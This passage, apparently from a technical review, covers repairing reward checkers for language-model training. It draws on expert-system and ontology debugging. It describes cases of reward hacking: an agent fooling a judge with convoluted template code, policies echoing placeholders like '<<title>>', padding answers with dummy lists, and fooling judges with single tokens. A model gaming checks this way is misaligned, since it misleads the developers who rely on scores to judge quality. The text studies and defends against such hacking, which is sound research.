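Rebuilding GARVAN-ES1 this way reduced it to about 550 simpler rules. Developers could add about ten rules an hour, up from two a day. Part of that gain may have come from rebuilding a system whose correct answers they mostly knew.

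### Years of maintenance

Rule bases still needed maintenance after corrections became faster. Menzies reports that GARVAN-ES1 needed important changes throughout its life, even though the laboratory equipment whose results it interpreted stayed the same. Its growth may have been slowing, but the institute retired the system before there were enough data to tell. The users of its successor, PEIRS, budgeted permanently for maintenance.

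*Ripple Down Rules*, a summary by the University of New South Wales, describes a pathology laboratory that had built more than 16,000 rules by 2006. Its pathologists added them as a small extension of their normal work. According to *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), activity logs from a company that sells such systems also show experts adding rules over years.

Expert systems could work well despite many faults. Menzies cites an audit that found numerous logical errors in five systems already in use. They still worked, apparently because everyday cases never reached the faulty rules. Compton and colleagues likewise see little practical use in checking every combination of attributes, because most combinations may never occur and experts start to speculate when asked about cases outside their experience. That argument is weaker for a reward checker, because training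 can steer the policy toward faults that everyday cases never reach.

Compton and colleagues also tested a way to warn people about unfamiliar cases. For each sequence of rules, the system records the values that earlier cases had for each attribute and warns when a new case has a different value. Suppose a system infers pregnancy from laboratory results and has no rule that excludes men. If every earlier patient diagnosed by those rules was a woman, the first man triggers a warning.

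When researchers rebuilt a medical system with 600 rules, this method warned them of every error but also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40 percent of cases. In larger tests with simulated experts, it caught many errors but not all. It considers each attribute separately, so a new combination of familiar values passes without a warning. A reward checker could use similar warnings to select outputs for human review, but they would help only if the developer recorded the feature that the policy was exploiting.

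### Finding the axioms behind a contradiction

Debugging an ontology often starts with an unsatisfiable class, one that can't have any members without causing a contradiction. Suppose an airline builds an ontology from several policy documents, and it contains these four axioms:

1. Every student ticket is a basic economy ticket.
2. No basic economy ticket is refundable.
3. Every student ticket is refundable.
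4. No student ticket is refundable.

The class of student tickets is unsatisfiable, because any member would have to be both refundable and not refundable. The ontology stays consistent only as long as it contains no individual student ticket. A checker that rewards outputs for being consistent with the ontology would therefore reject every output that describes a student ticket, including correct ones.

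A justification is a minimal set of axioms that yields a given conclusion, meaning that the conclusion no longer follows if any axiom is removed from the set. The conclusion that no student ticket can exist has two justifications, one consisting of axioms 3 and 4 and the other of axioms 1, 2 and 3. All four axioms together also yield it, but they are not a justification because some are unnecessary.

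Finding the axioms responsible for a conclusion is called axiom pinpointing. The term comes from Schlobach and Cornet's 2003 paper, *Non-Standard Reasoning Services for the Debugging of Description Logic Terminologies*. They developed their methods while working on DICE, a medical terminology. The historical overview in Peñaloza's *Explaining Axiom Pinpointing* describes how SNOMED CT, a clinical ontology with about half a million axioms, wrongly implied that every amputation of a finger was an amputation of a hand. Six axioms were responsible, and finding them manually would have been almost impossible.

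A simple way to find one justification is to delete axioms one at a time and put back only those that the conclusion needs. In the airline example, the program deletes axiom 1, and a reasoner confirms that student tickets are still impossible, so axiom 1 stays out. The same happens with axiom 2. The conclusion no longer follows without axiom 3, so the program restores that axiom. It restores axiom 4 for the same reason, which leaves the justification {3, 4}.

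This is a black-box method because it uses an ordinary reasoner unchanged. Glass-box methods modify the reasoner to record which axioms it uses. This avoids testing axioms one by one, but a quick trace can include unnecessary axioms, so developers often finish with the black-box procedure. In *Debugging incoherent terminologies*, Schlobach, Huang and colleagues built one algorithm that relies on an external reasoner and another with its own specialized reasoning method.

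### Searching for minimal repairs

Deleting an axiom from one justification may not remove the conclusion, because it can still follow from another justification. A repair has to remove at least one axiom from every justification. The removed axioms then form a hitting set, which is a set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection. Research groups in Maryland and Manchester adapted the computer scientist Raymond Reiter's hitting-set search to find all justifications, and the same search yields the minimal repairs.

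The search starts from the justification {3, 4}. Any other justification must lack axiom 3 or axiom 4, so the program tries deleting each in turn:

- Without axiom 3, student tickets are possible, so deleting axiom 3 is a repair.
- Without axiom 4, they are still impossible, and the program finds the justification {1, 2, 3}.
- Without axiom 4 and either axiom 1 or axiom 2, they are possible, which gives two more repairs.

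Deleting axioms 3 and 4 would also work, but deleting axiom 3 alone is enough. The minimal repairs have different consequences:

| Axioms deleted | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 | Student tickets are basic economy tickets and not refundable |
| 1 and 4 | Student tickets are refundable and not basic economy tickets |
| 2 and 4 | Student tickets are refundable basic economy tickets, and nothing rules out refunds for other basic economy tickets |

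Logic can't determine which repair matches the airline's policy, and the smallest repair isn't necessarily the right one. Suppose student tickets are both basic economy and refundable. Only the last repair preserves both facts, but it creates a coverage gap, because a checker that tests for consistency would now accept a refund for any basic economy ticket. A better repair would delete axiom 4 and narrow axiom 2 to "No basic economy ticket is refundable unless it is a student ticket." A search that only deletes axioms can't find this repair.

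### Costs and tests on real ontologies

The number of justifications can grow exponentially with the number of axioms. Suppose a conclusion follows through a chain of 20 steps, and either of two axioms is enough for each step. These 40 axioms give the conclusion 2²⁰ justifications, or more than a million. According to Peñaloza, tracing every cause can take exponential time even in a simple ontology language for which ordinary reasoning is fast.

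Real ontologies are usually more manageable. *Extracting Justifications from BioPortal Ontologies* (Horridge, Parsia and Sattler) tested black-box algorithms on a public repository of biomedical ontologies that varied widely in size and complexity. Course slides from the University of Manchester summarize results for about 250 of these ontologies. Programs could find one justification for every simple conclusion tested, and almost all justifications for almost all of those conclusions. One conclusion had 837 justifications, and some justifications contained as many as 37 axioms.

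Someone still has to understand the results, and the slides report that experts in the subject often can. However, *Justification Oriented Proofs in OWL*, by Horridge, Parsia and Sattler, found that some justifications in real ontologies are very hard to follow. A justification lists the premises but not the steps that connect them to the conclusion. *The Justificatory Structure of the NCBO BioPortal Ontologies*, by Bail, Horridge and colleagues, adds that many justifications for one conclusion make debugging considerably harder.

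Developers can reduce this work by starting with errors that cause others. If the airline's class of student tickets is unsatisfiable, any class of discounted student tickets is too, because all its members would be student tickets. Repairing the class of student tickets may repair both. The Manchester slides therefore recommend fixing root causes and running the reasoner again.

### Checks for common modeling mistakes

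OntoClean, a method by Nicola Guarino and Christopher Welty, helps developers find certain mistakes in how they arrange classes. The developer labels each class with general properties, such as whether its members could ever leave it. A person can't stop being a person without ceasing to exist, but a customer can stop being a customer. The axiom "every person is a customer" therefore breaks one of OntoClean's rules, even if a reasoner detects no contradiction. The result depends on people labeling the classes correctly.

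OOPS!, a scanner by María Poveda-Villalón and colleagues, checks an ontology against a catalogue of about 40 common mistakes. These include loops in the class hierarchy, classes unconnected to the rest of the ontology, and relations that don't specify which kinds of things they connect. It can also flag missing axioms stating that two classes have no members in common. Without such axioms, a reasoner may not detect an error when, for example, an ontology classifies the same ticket as both business and economy.

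These checks can flag a likely omission if it follows a known pattern, but they can't detect that the airline forgot a rule about passengers who have already flown.

### Why omissions need outside information

Pinpointing can find every minimal cause of a stated error, but it can't find a missing axiom because it only traces errors to axioms already in the ontology. After the better repair, the airline's ontology is consistent and every class can have members, but no axiom rules out a refund for a used ticket. If the ontology is used as the checker, an agent could earn a reward for granting that refund.

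A developer might discover this omission through a failed case, such as a customer asking for a refund after flying, or by asking whether used tickets are refundable and finding that the ontology gives no general answer. Attribute exploration can generate such questions automatically, but only about classes the developer has already named, so it wouldn't help if nobody had included "used ticket".

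The developer could also turn the omission into a contradiction that the program can trace by adding the constraint "No used ticket is refundable." This conflicts with axiom 3, which makes every student ticket refundable. If the ontology has a class of used student tickets, the reasoner will then report that class as unsatisfiable, and pinpointing will lead to the constraint and axiom 3.

Language models can suggest missing rules and repairs, but their suggestions need an outside check. Known correct solutions exposed the defective program tests that Gupta and Joshi describe. A comparison with the original guideline exposed the error in Shen and colleagues' program for urine samples.

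A reasoner cannot replace such a comparison. If a language model proposes the axiom "Every used business ticket is refundable," the reasoner would accept either this axiom or its opposite, because the repaired ontology contains nothing about business tickets. Someone has to check the airline's policy to choose between them.

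## Closing gaps during training

Tests before training can't find every gap, so developers also repair checkers while the policy is learning. The developer notices that the checker's scores no longer track real quality, finds the outputs responsible, changes the checker and resumes training. The new checker may have gaps of its own, so the developer repeats this process as needed.

### One pass through the loop

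*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) describes such a repair. Gaia2 tests AI agents in a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. Its checker compares every action that changes the phone's state against a list of correct actions. Details such as an email's ID must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text is equivalent to the text in the listed action.

When the researchers used this checker as a reward, the agent found a gap in the search tasks, where the only action that counts is the final message to the user. In one task, it had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. It sent long, convoluted template code that named nobody, and the judge accepted it. The code in such messages had grown more complex over training, until the judge could no longer evaluate it correctly.

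The researchers added a second judgment that is based only on a message's style and is the same for every task. They report that this addition stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking, but they give no rates from before or after the change.

The researchers' routine tests were unlikely to reveal the exploit in advance. These tests alter correct action lists in ways that should or should not change the verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this catches only "anticipated behaviors". The checker also agreed with human labels on 98 percent of 450 runs, but those runs came from various models attempting the tasks, not from a policy trained on the checker's verdicts.

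Resuming training can also fail. If every output the policy now gives for a prompt exploits the gap, the corrected checker rejects them all. The rewards are then equal, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The developer may have to return to a version of the policy saved before the exploit spread. Algorithms that reuse old outputs also need to correct the old rewards. Wan and colleagues mention PEBBLE, a robot-learning method that rescores its stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

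### Scoring the same outputs twice

The most direct way to detect whether a policy is exploiting its reward checker is to score its outputs with an evaluator it was not trained on. *Rubric Dropout* did this every 20 steps while an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical rubrics. The training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger held-out judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) graded the model's answers to 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts.

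The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the held-out judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent. It then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent by step 600. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In a similar run on science questions, the held-out score fell 22 points from its peak.

A gap between the training score and the held-out judge's score is weak evidence of a real decline in quality, since a stricter judge gives lower scores from the start. A constant difference in strictness can't make the held-out score fall while the training score rises, but a bias that grows as the outputs change could. For example, the held-out judge might dislike long lists while the policy writes longer and longer ones. The late outputs make a real decline more likely, since they were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of those in science reached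 the length limit.

The held-out judge costs 20 times as much per token, so it can't grade every output. Grading every 20 steps may be enough, because the policy in Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted biases took between 68 and 478 steps to start exploiting them.

### When both evaluators share a blind spot

Suppose the share of outputs that exploit a gap rises from 10 to 60 percent, and both evaluators accept all of them. Both scores rise by 50 points, just as they would if the policy had learned the task.

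*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from instruction following. A user asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like <<title>>, and the checker looks for matching brackets. A policy can pass by returning the literal text "<<title>>". A model trained without protection against such tricks scored 90.0 percent on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, although it often took shortcuts. IFEval also uses rules to check form, so it was a poor independent check on whether the model followed instructions.

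Language-model judges can also share blind spots. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. In another study, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled a stronger judge that was not used in training. One policy reached a win rate of 89.6 percent on a creative writing test.

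Adding more judges of the same kind therefore helps less than one would expect from their number. A second judge with the same rubric also can't detect that the rubric lacks a criterion. *Rubric Dropout* reduced this problem by evaluating with different rubrics, and physicians had written the ones for the medical prompts. A person, or a program that tests the result directly, would differ more from the training judge.

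### Trap instructions

Guo and colleagues detect shortcuts with "trip wires", which are prompts, such as the request for a blog title, that invite a known shortcut. A program flags outputs that copy the placeholder, fill a list with dummy entries, or repeat a letter to reach a required count. The hack rate is the share of trip wires for which the program flags the policy's output.

The traps never affect the reward, so training doesn't teach the policy to avoid them. When the reward came only from rules, the hack rate rose as high as 65.7 percent.

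People still have to design the traps, and Guo and colleagues leave automating this to future work. A low hack rate shows that the policy rarely takes the shortcuts somebody listed, but it could be taking others.

### Patching known gaps

To close the gap that the traps revealed, Guo and colleagues added a language model that judges whether the output does what the user wanted. An output earns a reward only if it passes both this check and the rules. They report that the hack rate fell from 14.5 to 7.6 percent. A smaller judge model also reduced hacking substantially.

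*TinyV* repairs false negatives instead. In an audit of mathematics questions, 38.5 percent of the 226,000 responses that a common rule checker had rejected were correct. These errors affected more questions as training went on, probably because the policy was trying new ways of writing answers. By the end, the checker had rejected at least one correct answer to about half of the questions.

TinyV sends only the answers rejected by the rule checker to a small 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which can overturn the rejection. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 51.8 to 54.5 percent for one policy and from 57.2 to 60.0 percent for another. Most of the gain came from a test designed around answers that are hard to check, and each policy did slightly worse on one of the other three tests.

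This design can't remove the rule checker's false positives, because the second model never receives answers the rule checker accepted. It can also add new ones. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported. That rate matters because, in the experiments described earlier, a policy learned to exploit another fine-tuned model by answering with a single "{".

A patch may also stop one exploit and leave similar ones open. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that accepted empty or meaningless answers containing certain tokens. Fine-tuning it on the known tokens cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight earlier collapses. A new search then found other tokens that fooled the repaired judges 8.75 to 31 percent of the time.

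### Attacking a rubric before the policy does

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run the repair loop before training, with language models in every role. An attacker writes a bad answer designed to get full marks. In one example, the rubric asks only for the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia passes. If the grader gives full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The loop runs for up to seven rounds.

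The researchers measured the quality of the rubrics by how often the rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score. The repaired rubrics did so 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria.

The method depended on the attacker writing an actual bad answer. When the attacker only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7 percent, and the repaired rubrics did worse than the originals on two of the nine test sets. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of these repairs penalized valid answers.

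They then trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods, often by a small margin. For one policy, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.3 percent, against 22.8 for the next best method. For another, it was 42.4 against 42.2. The researchers did not measure hacking during training, but they regard the gains after adjusting for length and style as indirect evidence that it decreased.

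The test for accepting a repair is also weak, because it only requires the bad answer's score to drop. In the earlier fever example, the long answer with the dangerous aspirin advice met all five criteria and the short, safe answer met two. *Rubric Armor* weights criteria equally, so with a sixth criterion against aspirin, the long answer would score 5/6 and the short one 3/6. The repair would pass the test, yet training would still favor the dangerous answer over the safe one. The repair would help only once the policy also produced a long answer without the aspirin advice, which would score 6/6.

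### Varying the checker

*Rubric Dropout* ignores a random selection of criteria at each training step without changing the rubric itself. It scores all outputs for the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. If half of the criteria are dropped at each step, an answer that beats another only because it meets the criterion "well organized" wins in only about half of the steps. An answer that is better on many criteria keeps most of its lead.

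The table lists the held-out judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. POW3R, an alternative method, gives more weight to criteria on which the current outputs differ.

| Reward in training | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 30 percent dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
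| 50 percent dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| POW3R | 31.0 | 27.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

Criterion dropout barely changed the best scores, but it slowed the decline that followed. In science, the score still fell by 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped, versus 21.5 points without dropout. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, dropping half of the medical criteria made no difference. Each result comes from a single run.

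Several criteria often express the same requirement, which weakens the method. If three criteria reward good organization and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises that chance to one in two. Dropping blocks improved the held-out score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the field and model size.

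Dropout can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. The long answer about the fever meets every criterion in the original rubric, so it gets full marks whichever ones are dropped.

Revising the rubric as the policy changes could add missing criteria. Several methods do this, including *MetaRubric*, but there is little evidence on whether they prevent hacking. POW3R adapts the weights to the policy without rewriting any criteria, and it ended up performing worse than ordinary training. *Rubric Dropout* suggests that POW3R may concentrate the reward on the criteria the policy is learning to game. This result comes from one run of a simplified version, so it is weak evidence about methods that write new criteria.

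### Stopping early or restraining the policy

A developer who can detect the decline can also stop training and keep the best saved version. In the medical runs, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a score of 31.2, compared with a late average of 30.1 with dropout. In the science runs, the scores were 67.5 and 57.4. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates the peak somewhat, but probably not by ten points. Dropout is therefore most useful when the developer has no good held-out evaluator or needs to keep training for other reasons.

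Penalizing drift from the starting model is a weaker safeguard. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, policies without the intent check had high hack rates even with such a penalty. The penalty applies equally to useful and harmful changes, and a short cheat such as "<<title>>" may require little drift.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that several published models satisfied more constraints after training with rule rewards but gave worse answers. Their method, CALIF, adds a bonus that depends on the probability the frozen starting model assigns to the output given the request without the constraints. An output that satisfies the constraints but ignores the request should therefore receive little bonus. Models trained this way beat their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons on rubric-based tests. The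 bonus could undervalue good answers that the starting model would rarely give.

### What the strategies cost

| Strategy | Labor | Computation | Lost learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch known gaps | Someone must recognize each gap and check the repair | 6 percent more training time for TinyV; several rounds of model calls per rubric for *Rubric Armor* | Little, unless a patch rejects good outputs |
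| Vary the checker | Almost none | No extra judge calls | Little with 20 to 50 percent of criteria dropped; at 60 percent, the medical score fell below ordinary training |
| Stop early | Choosing a held-out evaluator | Occasional grading by a stronger judge | Whatever the policy would have learned later |
| Penalize drift | Almost none | Little | 1.1 points on IFEval in Guo and colleagues' full system |

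Of these strategies, only patching corrects what the checker rewards, so it is worth the labor for gaps that affect many prompts. The multiplication experiments described earlier support prioritizing those gaps. Stopping training early is the best protection against gaps nobody has identified, provided the evaluator doesn't have the same gaps.

### Does the loop recreate the knowledge acquisition bottleneck?

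Builders of expert systems had to wait for a case to go wrong, or think of one themselves, to find a gap in their rules. Training produces many such cases, and an exploit that matters becomes common enough to find in a small sample of outputs. This makes gaps easier to find, but someone still has to recognize the outputs as wrong and write a rule that rejects them without rejecting good ones.

Anyone could see that Gaia2's template code did not answer the question, but it may take a physician to notice a false claim in a fluent medical answer, and physicians often disagree about borderline answers. In robotics, Wan and colleagues describe human verdicts as the closest to what the designer wants but too expensive to collect at scale. The robot-learning method ThriftyDAgger offers one way to ration them. It limits human help to situations that are unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, and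 it keeps to a fixed budget. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that when language models were learning from their own answers, correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

Models can also do much of this work. Two large language models labeled the training examples for TinyV's small model. When people checked 200 answers that both large models had called correct, they found one error. *Rubric Armor* automates the whole loop and keeps a record of past attacks and repairs, which it consults before each revision, much as ripple-down rules keep the case behind each correction.

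The defective program tests mentioned earlier, which language models had written as repairs, come from an audit. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same audit, a repair loop that ran its proposals in an isolated environment fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. Models can propose rules at low cost, even if many are wrong, as long as a reliable check filters out the bad ones.

Programming tasks often come with a known correct solution that can serve as this filter. Open-ended questions usually have no such solution, so *Rubric Armor* relies on another model's judgment, and Yang and colleagues warn that this judge's errors can end up in the rubric. If none of the models has learned that aspirin is dangerous for a baby with a fever, nothing would lead the attacker to try recommending it, and the judge would not reject the answer. The missing criterion would then have to come from a physician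 or a medical reference.
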